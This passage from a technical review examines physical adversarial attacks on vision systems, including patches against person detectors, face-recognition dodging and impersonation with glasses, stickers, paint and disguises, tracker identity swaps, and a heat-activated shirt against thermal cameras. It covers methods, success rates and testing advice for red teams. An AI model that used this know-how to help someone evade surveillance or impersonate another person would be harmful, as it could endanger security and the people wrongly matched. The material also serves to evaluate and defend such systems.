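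**Distance and angle.** Shrestha and colleagues used a patch two metres wide and 256 pixels across, seen from an altitude at which each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The camera records the patch at about 36 pixels on each side, so roughly seven pixels of the design merge into one in each direction, however well it is printed. A flat patch also looks smaller when viewed at an angle, and shrinks to about a third of its apparent area at 70 degrees from straight on. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) concludes that such changes of scale invariably weaken the pattern. But distant objects are also harder to detect, so the attack as a whole does not always become less effective with distance.

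**Camera processing.** A camera's built-in processor alters what the sensor records by filling in missing colours, removing noise, sharpening edges and correcting the brightness. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) presents attacks tuned to one camera's processing or lens, with success rates above 90%. The attacks did not affect other cameras feeding the same classifier. An attacker who does not know which camera is in use can train a pattern against many. Wei et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, simulated a camera whose settings shifted to weaken the patch while the patch adapted. The resulting patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones. Changing the camera changes the system under test, even if the detector stays the same.

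Surveillance cameras usually compress video before sending it. Compression discards fine detail and often stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so patterns with large, smooth areas should be degraded less than finely textured ones. Published tests rarely separate compression from the other losses, so it is hard to say how much of the total loss it causes.

These losses affect some patterns more than others, so the design that works best on a computer may not work best outdoors. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid around a vehicle cut the detector's confidence by 86%, and a patch on the roof cut it by 73%. The roof patch worked better outdoors. On a side street, vehicles with a roof patch kept 20% to 34% of their normal confidence score, while those surrounded by strips kept 43% to 75%. Woo and Lee, whose table of outdoor results cites an earlier study, attribute the difference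 to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

Physical tests can also be too small to be conclusive. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed patches on model vehicles and recorded no successes. Their sample could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

### Old patterns and new detectors

The detector under attack may be several generations newer than the one the attacker used to compute the pattern. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared its own pattern with published ones, all computed on YOLOv2, a detector from 2017. The table shows the share of people that each detector missed in simulated pictures. The "n" marks the smallest version of a detector.

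| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier patterns | 40–69% | 2–8% | 2–7% | 2–5% |
| AdvReal, a more recent pattern | 54% | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 36% | 33% | 8% |

The earlier patterns are nearly useless against the newer detectors. Their real effect is probably even smaller, because the figures include people the detectors would have missed in ordinary clothes. AdvSerial keeps some of its effect on YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n but little on YOLOv12n. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reported a similar problem, with patches made for YOLOv2 succeeding only 10% to 14% of the time against its immediate successor.

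Such comparisons measure the drop but don't isolate its cause. Changes in design are a plausible one. Older YOLO versions calculate an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains an object, and many patches work by lowering it. YOLOv10 has no such score and also chooses its final boxes differently. A pattern that exploits how one version scores boxes may therefore fail on a later version that scores them differently.

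Some older patterns may simply be weak, even against the detector used to compute them. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed AdvYOLO, an earlier patch, on Faster R-CNN. In digital tests with people in varied poses, it hid them from that detector only 2.7% of the time. Its 0.1% success rate against YOLOv9 may therefore reflect a weak patch rather than a failure to transfer. Success rates also tend to fall when another team repeats an attack. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports 92.7% against a detector of the R-CNN family and 49.5% against YOLOv8 without access to that model. When Yan and colleagues tested the attack, they got 43% against Faster R-CNN and 37% against YOLOv8.

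Evidence is mixed on whether patterns transfer best between closely related detectors. A pattern that Huang and colleagues computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, while patterns from YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. However, another table in the same paper gives 79% for a YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN, which is difficult to reconcile with that range. Yan and colleagues' pattern succeeded against YOLOv9 56% of the time when they computed it on Faster R-CNN, but only 14% of the time when they computed it on the more closely related YOLOv8.

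Transformer-based detectors give equally mixed results. Patterns that Huang and colleagues made using one such detector succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models. When Bayer and colleagues tested 280 patches against 28 detectors in 2024, the patches made using another transformer-based detector were among the worst at transferring. Neither attackers nor testers can reliably tell from a model's family whether it will make a good substitute.

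The size and strength of the substitute model seem to be better predictors of how well a patch transfers. In the 2024 comparison, larger models generally produced patches that transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the patches that transferred best, and also resisted other models' patches well. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) retrained YOLOv10 on pictures containing patches, computed new patches against the retrained model, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Patches from later rounds were more effective against other YOLO detectors than those from the first.

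A newer detector may therefore resist older patterns and still be vulnerable to one computed for it. Yan and colleagues' pattern succeeded 67% of the time against YOLOv8 when they computed it on YOLOv8 itself. If a red team downloads a well-known patch from 2019 and it fails, the team has tested the system only against an attacker who reuses an existing pattern. A more demanding test uses patterns computed on the agency's own detector or, if the supplier refuses access, on several large and recent substitutes.

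## Glasses, make-up and disguises against face recognition

Someone trying to fool face recognition can wear a computed pattern on glasses, on a sticker or as face paint. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, found 40 papers on physical attacks from 2016 to 2024, and most of the tests took place in laboratories. In recent trials with volunteers, plain disguises worked about as well as computed patterns, and sometimes better.

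### Lowering one score or raising another

Let *f*(*x*) be the embedding of a face picture *x*, and let δ be the change that the pattern makes to the picture. The attacker's two possible goals are then:

- Dodging: choose δ to minimise cos(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*r*)), where *r* is a reference photograph of the wearer.
- Impersonation: choose δ to maximise cos(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*t*)), where *t* is a reference photograph of the target.

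In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) used slightly rescaled versions of both formulas to compute forehead stickers for ten volunteers, who sat half a metre from a camera. The dodging stickers cut the volunteers' average similarity to their own reference photographs from 0.92 to 0.31. The impersonation stickers raised their average similarity to another volunteer from 0.09 to 0.30. With a match threshold of 0.40, the average dodging score would avoid a match by 0.09, and the average impersonation score would be 0.10 too low for a match.

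The table applies three illustrative thresholds to each volunteer's average score.

| Match threshold | Volunteers who dodge | Volunteers who impersonate their target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Impersonation is harder than dodging because an impersonator has to push the embedding in one particular direction, while a dodger can push it in almost any. Embeddings commonly have 512 numbers, and at that size two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An arbitrary change to a face therefore has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.40 with a chosen stranger, though it may well prevent a match with the wearer. The impersonator also has to overcome their own features, most of which the pattern leaves uncovered.

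### Printed spectacle frames

The best-known early attack used glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed a colour pattern for broad frames, printed it on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to a real pair. The frames covered about 6% of the face image. Three of the researchers wore them in a windowless room, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression.

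The target systems were classifiers trained on either 10 or 143 people, and they gave each person a probability instead of comparing embeddings. A wearer dodged recognition if anyone else got the highest probability. In the last column, the target's probability also had to exceed a threshold that the team had set to keep false matches rare.

| System | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
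|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each wearer tried to impersonate a different, randomly chosen person on each system, and the results suggest that impersonation is much harder for some pairs of wearer and target than for others. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate should therefore do better than one who needs a particular identity. Wearer C fooled the smaller system only with larger frames. The team suspected that the system had learned to associate glasses with C, the only person who wore them in its training pictures.

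These rates are weak evidence about current systems. According to Zheng and colleagues, such frames fail against models that compare embeddings and were trained on tens of thousands of people. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, presented an improved method for designing the frames. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested that method for impersonation and found that it worked on digital pictures but failed when people wore the glasses. The paper attributes the failure to the small area of the frames and the models' larger training sets.

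The 2016 team also attacked a commercial recognition service that they had trained on ten people but whose internals they could not see. They added frames to photographs digitally and searched for colours that raised the target's score. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, so a generous limit on queries would not have stopped them. For dodging, frames in random colours worked immediately on several pictures, so a wearer who only wants to avoid a match may not need to compute a pattern.

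### Stickers, hats and masks

A forehead sticker has more room for a pattern than a spectacle frame. Zheng and colleagues simulated the printer's colour errors, the bend of the paper on the forehead, and changes in pose, light and expression. Their program started with the conditions in which the sticker worked best and gradually added harder ones. The forehead sticker did only somewhat better than AdvHat, an earlier sticker worn on a hat, which in the same trial reduced the wearers' similarity to themselves to 0.38 and raised their similarity to the target to 0.24.

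Both designs were developed against a known model. When the team tested the forehead stickers on three other models, similarity to the target rose by only 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.21 on the original model. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, finds that a black-box attacker gains much more from knowing a model's architecture than from knowing its training data. An agency that discloses which architecture it uses may therefore be helping attackers more than it realises.

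Having to wear the pattern lowers the attacker's success rate further. In the 2020 tests, which used stickers on the face, impersonation succeeded half as often on average in physical tests as in digital ones. Wearers who looked straight into the camera, as a border gate requires, rarely fooled ArcFace, a widely used model.

A mask can change the shape of the face as well as its colours. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a textured, 3D-printed piece worn on the face evaded both the recognition model and the software that checks for fake faces. The method needs special equipment and the piece has to fit the wearer precisely, so it is impractical for most casual users, though a state could use it.

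### Face paint in simulation and on real faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that anyone could paint on their face and that would work against any model. They limited the design to stripes or chevrons, so the program only had to choose colours, widths and angles. They optimised patterns on four models and tested them on ten, of which seven were convolutional networks, the older design, and three were transformers. In half of the runs, the program could use only colours close to those on a fixed list.

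The first tests blended the patterns into photographs of public figures. For a more realistic simulation, the team then had an image generator, GPT-5.2, paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. With the best pattern, a set of chevrons in freely chosen colours, the models recognised 26% of same-person pairs on average, compared with 88% and 86% for two random patterns. The redrawing itself did not cause these errors, since pictures redrawn without a pattern still matched the right person at least 98% of the time.

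The team then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds. They took 1,120 photographs, covering five head positions and two distances, with and without glasses for those who normally wore them. The models recognised 99.5% of pairs without paint, 95% with a random pattern, 83% with the best stripes from the colour list and 80% with the best chevrons. The table gives the chevron results by model.

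| Model | Type | Recognised, simulated paint | Recognised, real paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | Convolutional | 16% | 49% |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | Convolutional | 4% | 55% |
| SFace | Convolutional, synthetic training faces | 4% | 68% |
| IDiff-Face | Convolutional, synthetic training faces | 37% | 79% |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 31% | 80% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 50% | 91% |
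| SwinFace | Transformer | 49% | 94% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44% | 94% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 12% | 95% |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 17% | 97% |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation exaggerates the effect but generally ranks patterns and models correctly. The three patterns keep their order on real faces, although the gap between stripes and chevrons shrinks from 43 percentage points to under three. The ranking of models is less reliable. IResNet100 was the third most vulnerable model in simulation but the second most robust on real faces. A team that uses simulated paint to choose between products could easily choose the wrong one.

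The real photographs were an easy test for the models because the team took each person's pictures on one day in good, even light. The unpainted scores were therefore probably well above the threshold, and the paint moved them towards it but often not past it. A stricter threshold should help the wearer, so a large search, which needs a strict threshold, may miss more painted faces than the table suggests. Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they were painted, which is anecdotal but consistent with this.

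On real faces, the random pattern produced roughly a quarter of the drop, so some of the drop comes from having any paint on the face. The paper acknowledges that covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity, and presents the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. The Luxembourg Army funded the work, and the paper mentions military uses of the patterns with restricted colours.

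### Patches against matching between cameras

When a face is too small to recognise, a system can compare pictures of the whole person from different cameras, a task called person re-identification. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) attacked both this task and face recognition in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*. They trained a network that produces a patch in a single pass from a picture of the attacker and, for impersonation, a picture of the target. An attacker who has the trained network can get a patch for a new target without running the optimisation again.

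The paper's most striking result, a fall in mean average precision from 90% to 0.4%, comes from whole-body pictures of pedestrians, not faces. Mean average precision measures how near the top of the search results the right person's other pictures appear.

| Patch | Network used to compute it | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Computed | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Computed to look natural | 5% | 43% |

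The second network had a different architecture but was trained on the same pictures in the same way, which makes transfer easier than against an unknown product. Even so, the natural-looking patch lost much of its effect, and the right person still came first in 87% of searches. Making the patch three times smaller also weakened the attack, raising precision from 0.3% to 60%. The team pasted all the patches digitally at random positions rather than printing them, so the results do not show what a patch on a coat would do.

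On faces, impersonation succeeded 54% of the time against a ResNet50 model and 27% of the time against FaceNet, partly because the ResNet50 model already gave unpatched pictures of different people an average similarity of about 0.66. The patch needed to add only 0.11 to reach an average of 0.77. On FaceNet, the patch raised average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, while similarity to the real person fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. If both people were on the watchlist, the system would usually still rank the real person first. A test that checks only whether the target's score passes the threshold would count some of these cases as successful impersonations.

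### Disguises that designers invented

Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers what a person would do to avoid recognition, without telling them how the software worked. The designers came up with 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop. The researchers merged similar ones, tried 50 on themselves and found 19 that beat every combination of camera and model they had. All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false facial parts that left this area visible failed, as did most of the make-up.

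The researchers turned the successful ideas into seven disguises that volunteers could wear comfortably. Three were snoods, thin tubes of fabric pulled over the face, printed with crosses, blobs or lines. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a "halo" hat that lit the face with white light and a "rainbow" hat that lit it with moving colours. In the larger trial, each of the 39 volunteers walked up to a camera at a mock control gate once without a disguise and once in each version of the disguises. The system identified the volunteer as whichever person it had recognised in the most frames.

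The team ran the recordings through six open-source models in 2023 and three newer ones in 2024. The table gives the share of correct identifications in each year for the best combination of model and settings.

| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9 people) | Black (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Glasses, light on | 59% → 73% | 89% → 100% | 62% → 88% |
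| Rainbow hat, light on | 68% → 76% | 89% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Halo hat, light on | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |
| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Snood, crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood, blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood, lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |

The figures overstate how well the software would perform in use, because they take the best model for each disguise, and an operator cannot switch models as people walk up. Several of the 2023 configurations identified nobody in a snood. The percentages also appear to leave out recordings in which the software registered no face. The 33% for white volunteers in the blob snood is based on six registered faces across all 22 people, compared with 391 when they wore no disguise. With groups of eight or nine, one person changes the result by 11 to 13 percentage points,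 so small differences between the groups mean little.

Even without a disguise, accuracy depended on the model. In 2023, Facenet512 at its best settings identified every white volunteer, while ArcFace identified 77% and VGG-Face 73%. In 2024, QMagFace identified all of them, ElasticFace 95% and GhostFaceNet 86%. QMagFace also gave most of the best results against disguises, perhaps because its developers designed it for turned and partly covered faces. The snoods lost most of their effect on white and brown volunteers within a year, which suggests that test results for a disguise go out of date quickly.

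Some of the electronic disguises' effect came from the object itself, even with its light off. In 2023 the best configuration identified 73% of white volunteers in the glasses with the light off and 59% with it on. For the rainbow hat, it identified 64% with the light off and 68% with it on, so the coloured light contributed nothing. A test of a new device should include a trial with it switched off.

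Simple disguises such as goggles can work as well as computed ones because they hide the features around the eyes from every model, so they do not depend on an attack transferring from one model to another. They also do not need exact colours or precise alignment with the face. A computed pattern leaves most of the face visible and has to outweigh those features, which is difficult when the model is unknown or has learned to cope with partial views. Petrelli and colleagues found that make-up, a projected face and a mask printed with a nose and mouth all failed in their own tests, although other teams had reported success with computed versions. They infer that the earlier attacks worked because of the computation rather than the type of disguise.

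The drawback of simple disguises is that an officer at a gate can ask a traveller to take off goggles or pull down a snood. Glasses with a computed pattern are more likely to pass as ordinary eyewear, which was one of Sharif and colleagues' aims. No trial has yet compared a computed pattern with a plain covering on the same people, so the two sets of percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

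### Projected light and faces that the software does not find

Light can change how a face looks without make-up. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that projected computed patterns onto faces and worked against two open-source systems and one commercial one in tests with 50 people. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a similar setup with a web camera and a projector, as well as a cap that shone infrared dots onto the wearer's face. A projector that has to stand in front of a motionless person is of little use in a station. Petrelli and colleagues mounted a small projector on a bicycle helmet and reported that its geometric pattern worked in the laboratory, but they could not make the device small enough for the volunteers to wear.

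The halo hat was the only disguise that worked better on white volunteers in 2024 than in 2023. Petrelli and colleagues explain that bright light washes out the nose and the outline of a white face. Their results do not support their other claim, that the light makes black faces easier to recognise. In 2023 the best configuration identified 88% of black volunteers with the light off and 75% with it on, a difference of one person. The light did raise the number of faces the software registered, from 152 to 186, so it may have made black faces easier to find without making them easier to identify.

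An attacker can also stop the software from detecting the face at all. Sharif and colleagues tried this on Viola-Jones, then the most popular face detector. Viola-Jones runs a series of tests on each part of a picture and rejects that part at the first failure, so the attacker only has to make the face fail one test. By altering pixels on the face, the team hid 19 of 20 faces. After they digitally added accessories such as a wig and a winter hat, they hid all 20, with less than a fifth as much change per pixel. They did not try the attack on real faces. Most current detectors are neural networks, which work differently from Viola-Jones.

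Infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record, has hidden real faces. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), a volunteer wore a device that shone infrared light, and the software found no face in any frame of the video. The paper also used infrared light for impersonation, which needed careful calibration for each attempt. Petrelli and colleagues' infrared glasses failed in daylight with one of their cameras. An ultraviolet version worked in all the lighting they tried, but it was bulky, so the volunteers wore glasses with weaker visible light instead. Their trial therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could do with light.

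The system still records the path of someone who hides only their face, and a guard may notice a glowing or blank face. Recording how often the system finds a body without a face could help detect these disguises, though people who look away or wear scarves would produce the same signal.

### Watchlist size and enrolment photographs

A disguise that fails when the system searches a short list of faces may work when the list is longer. Petrelli and colleagues used one fixed configuration of QMagFace to search first among only the 39 volunteers, and then among the volunteers plus 3,000 strangers. The table gives the share of correct identifications for each search.

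| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 95% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 88% |
| Halo hat, light on | 32% → 24% | 89% → 89% | 75% → 75% |
| Goggles | 50% → 24% | 67% → 11% | 38% → 12% |
| Snood, crosses | 95% → 68% | 100% → 75% | 88% → 75% |
| Snood, blobs | 71% → 30% | 78% → 75% | 38% → 38% |
| Snood, lines | 62% → 20% | 78% → 75% | 0% → 12% |

The longer list barely affected accuracy for undisguised faces but greatly reduced it for people in goggles. A few visible features may be enough to pick one person out of 39, but among 3,000 others somebody is likely to look more similar. A supplier's claim that its accuracy holds up as the list grows could therefore be true for undisguised faces but badly wrong for disguised ones.

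This explanation applies to systems that name the most similar person. If a system applies a threshold instead, a dodger's score against their own photograph does not depend on who else is on the list. The list's length still matters indirectly, because operators usually set a stricter threshold for a longer list.

A longer list of enrolled people can make it harder to impersonate a particular person, because the system may match the attacker to someone else. In Sharif and colleagues' digital tests, computed frames succeeded in every impersonation attempt on the lists of 10 and 143 people, but in only 92% of attempts on a list of 2,622. But a longer list helps an attacker who can use a match to any enrolled person, for instance to get through a staff entrance.

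Dodging can also shift suspicion onto somebody else. In the 2023 trial, the software misidentified white volunteers as one bearded man 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. There were ten disguised walks for each undisguised one, so the rate less than doubled, but he was already the most common false match. A man like him on a real watchlist would be stopped repeatedly because of other people's disguises.

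A dodger's starting score depends on the enrolment photograph. Zheng and colleagues' volunteers started at 0.92 because their reference photographs came from the same series of sessions. Someone enrolled with a ten-year-old passport picture may start much lower, so a weaker disguise may be enough. However, Zheng and colleagues used the same reference photograph to compute and score each sticker, and a real attacker seldom knows which picture the agency holds.

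Enrolling several photographs of each person should in principle make dodging harder, because the dodger has to stay below the match threshold against all of them. It should also make impersonation easier, because one match is enough. When Petrelli and colleagues added four video frames of each volunteer to the original portrait, accuracy on undisguised faces fell by 20%. They suggest that the extra pictures brought different people's embeddings closer together. The frames were probably also of poorer quality than the portraits, so the trial does not show whether adding four good portraits would have the same effect. An agency that plans to enrol extra pictures would have to test them on its own system, with both disguised and undisguised faces.

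## Clothing and coverings against detectors, trackers and thermal cameras

A detector can still find a person with a disguised face because the rest of the body is visible. Patterned clothing and vehicle wraps target the detector itself. Researchers have used printed patterns to hide people from detectors since 2019, but success rates vary widely. The best-known demonstrations of 2026 produced striking pictures but very few figures on how often they worked.

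### How a detection disappears

A detector typically scores thousands of overlapping candidate boxes in each frame. It drops every box that scores below the detection threshold. If several of the remaining boxes cover the same person, it keeps the one with the highest score. To hide someone, a pattern therefore has to lower the score of every box around that person below the threshold.

The average fall in confidence is a poor guide to how often a pattern hides anyone. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a man in a plain coat produces candidates that score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.63. In a patterned coat, they score 0.52, 0.40 and 0.31. The pattern has cut the best score by more than 40%, but the system still draws a box. If the best score were 0.49, it would not draw one.

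The pattern does not need to cover the whole person, because the network bases each score on features from across the bounding box. A computed pattern on the chest can produce signals strong enough to outweigh those from a visible head and legs.

A camera still records a person whose patterned clothing fools the detector. As Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City who designs such patterns, told Wilmore (2026) in *No Recognition*, "you're still on video". An agency that keeps its footage can run a newer detector over it later, so a person whose shirt works today may still be detected once the software improves.

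Some cameras save a picture only when the detector finds something. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a detector may trigger the recording as well as the alert. If such a system misses a person, there is no picture to review later. A red team should find out early whether the system it is testing works this way, because a missed detection does much more damage if nothing else records the scene.

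### From cardboard to whole garments

Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch, now usually called AdvYOLO, was a colourful print on cardboard that a person held in front of their body. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues tested it digitally on photographs of pedestrians. It hid 35% of the people YOLOv3 had detected without it, 30% of those Faster R-CNN had detected, and 25% of those detected by DETR, an early transformer-based detector. Yan and colleagues measured a rate of 2.7% against Faster R-CNN. The two teams used different pictures and poses, so a patch's success rate means little without a description of the test.

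Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues tracked how a shirt changed shape as its wearer moved, and applied the same distortions to the pattern while computing it. They printed the pattern as a rectangle from the upper chest to above the waist. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots*, it hid people 52% to 63% of the time in the physical world, depending on the training algorithm.

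Simulating a clothed body remains difficult. Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap* describes an engineer's attempts with duct tape and with cardboard squares, both arranged according to a simulation. Both failed on a real person because the simulation did not capture how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows. The squares also did not stay on and facing the camera.

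A picture on the chest also works only from the front. Long and colleagues report that their shirt works within 35° of straight on. If that holds on both sides, the shirt covers 70 of the 360 degrees around the wearer, or about a fifth. A second copy on the back would double that share but still leave the sides exposed.

Whole-garment textures are meant to solve this by repeating a motif across the cloth, so that some complete copies face the camera whichever way the wearer turns. Swearingen uses repeating tiles for most of his patterns, partly because they survive when the fabric is cut, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*. But each copy is smaller than a single large picture, so its details should blur at a shorter distance.

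Results for whole outfits depend heavily on who does the testing. The success rate of UV-Attack, which computes a clothing texture on simulated moving bodies, fell by more than half when another team tested it. Differences between wearers may matter too, but clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the person wore the clothes, according to a research review covered in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). A red team that tests one shirt on one person could easily over- or underestimate the threat.

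### Lost and swapped identities

A tracker typically keeps a lost path open for a while in case the person reappears. If it waits 30 frames and the camera records 15 frames a second, a person whom the detector picks up again within two seconds keeps the same path. After a longer gap, the tracker treats them as a new person and starts a new path.

That may be all an attacker needs. If an alert depends on one person staying near a fence for ten minutes, breaking the path every few minutes prevents the alert, even though the detector finds the person in nearly every frame.

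A tracker can swap two people's identities even when no boxes are missing. When two people cross, the tracker must match each new box to a path. It may score each possible match on position and appearance, then choose the combination with the highest total. In a hypothetical example, person A wears a pattern that changes the position or appearance of A's box, and person B wears ordinary clothes.

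| Pair or total | A in a plain shirt | A in a patterned shirt |
|---|---|---|
| A's box with A's path | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A's box with B's path | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B's box with B's path | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B's box with A's path | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for the right pairing | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Total for the swapped pairing | 1.1 | 1.2 |

With the pattern, the tracker chooses the swapped pairing by a margin of 0.1. It then updates its stored data for each path from the wrong box, so once the two people separate, the new frames seem to confirm the mistake. The pattern has to work only during the few frames when they cross, whereas a hiding attack has to keep working. If the system had already attached a name to A's path, that name may now follow B.

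Dela Cruz and colleagues describe research on attacking this matching step. One attack, Tracklet-Switch, makes trackers swap two people's paths, and Pang and colleagues have shown that an attacker can blind or distract multi-person trackers. The methods range from digitally altering the video to using printable patches. On a street, the attacker also needs someone to cross paths with at the right moment, which an accomplice could arrange.

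A pattern that shifts a detector's bounding box could help with such an attack. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, has developed patterns that can make a detector put a person or vehicle in the wrong place. The patterns do not have to cover the whole object or face the camera squarely.

Trackers also swap people's identities in crowds without any attack, so a tester should film the same people crossing in plain shirts and count the swaps in both sets of recordings.

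### What a thermal camera sees

The term "infrared camera" covers two different kinds of device. Many night-vision cameras shine near-infrared light on the scene and record the reflection, as an ordinary camera does with a flash. The infrared lights that fooled face detectors worked on cameras sensitive to near-infrared light. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the much longer infrared waves that warm surfaces give off.

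The thermal signal from a surface is roughly

signal = ε · *B*(*T*) + (1 − ε) · *B*(*T*₀)

- ε is the surface's emissivity, the share of heat radiation it gives off compared with a perfect emitter.
- *T* is the surface's temperature, and *T*₀ is the temperature of its surroundings.
- *B* is the radiation of a perfect emitter at a given temperature.

The second term is radiation from the surroundings that the surface reflects. Colour does not appear in the formula, so ink matters only if it changes ε or *T*. Ordinary inks and fabrics tend to have similar emissivities, mostly around 0.9 or higher. If two inks differ in emissivity by 0.02, their apparent temperatures differ by about 0.02 × (*T* − *T*₀), or 0.2°C on a shirt 10°C warmer than its surroundings. The camera may just be able to show the pattern, but the wearer still appears nearly 10°C warmer than the background.

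Ink can have more effect if it changes the cloth's temperature, as dark colours do in sunshine. Long and colleagues mention an earlier patch, CDUPatch, that links printed colours to their thermal responses. It would presumably need the sun or another heat source to work. Most attacks on thermal cameras use something other than ink. Dela Cruz and colleagues list heated bulbs, blocks, stickers and special clothing among the methods.

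### A shirt that changes when heated

Long and colleagues designed a T-shirt to hide its wearer from ordinary and thermal cameras at once. They published the work in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The shirt looks plain black until the wearer switches on thin heating pads that run on a power bank. At about 30°C, the black dye turns transparent and reveals a coloured pattern underneath, while the warm pads form a shape visible to thermal cameras. The change takes about 50 seconds.

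The pattern is an irregular polygon. The team's program first searches for an outline that hides people from a thermal detector, since a thermal camera records only the shape of the heat. It then keeps that outline and computes colours inside it to fool a visible-light detector.

The table shows the share of previously detected people that each detector missed after the team added the pattern digitally. AdvIB is an earlier pattern made for thermal cameras.

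| Pattern | Pictures | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvYOLO (2019) | Visible | 34.6% | 31.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Heated shirt | Visible | 54.4% | 49.9% | 46.8% | 38.4% |
| AdvIB | Thermal | 72.7% | 75.1% | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Heated shirt | Thermal | 85.4% | 88.6% | 83.3% | 80.2% |

The thermal patterns work much better than the visible ones, possibly because thermal images have no colour and little texture. The detector may therefore rely more on the outline of the body, which a hot shape disrupts.

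The physical results are harder to assess. Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, including a lift, a shopping centre and a street. The main text shows pictures of these trials but does not give the number of wearers, walks or frames. The rate is surprisingly high. If a system reports anyone found by either of its detectors, the shirt has to evade both, so its success rate cannot exceed its rate against the harder one. For YOLOv5, the digital results put that limit at about 50%, although the visible and thermal figures come from different sets of pictures. Success rates also usually fall when a digital pattern is put on cloth. The team made shirts only from its ten best patterns, which may explain part of the difference, but an independent trial that reported counts would be more useful evidence than more pictures.

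The choice of threshold also makes the shirt look more effective. The team counted a person as hidden when the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. In its main example, confidence fell from about 0.85 to below 0.4 on both cameras, so an operator using a threshold of 0.3 might still detect the wearer. All four detectors date from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Beyond 30 metres, the shirt's coloured pattern becomes too small and blurred to work reliably, although the heated shape still fools the thermal detector. The dye changes between 28°C and 32°C, so the pattern might appear by itself on a hot day. Anyone watching the thermal image would probably notice the glowing polygon on the wearer's chest.

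Long and colleagues present the shirt as privacy protection, but several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, whose foundation helped fund the project. A shirt that looks ordinary until its wearer nears a camera would be at least as useful to an intelligence officer as to a protester. A tester who films the wearer only at the start of a walk, before the shirt changes, may record a plain black T-shirt and no attack.

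### The public demonstrations of 2026

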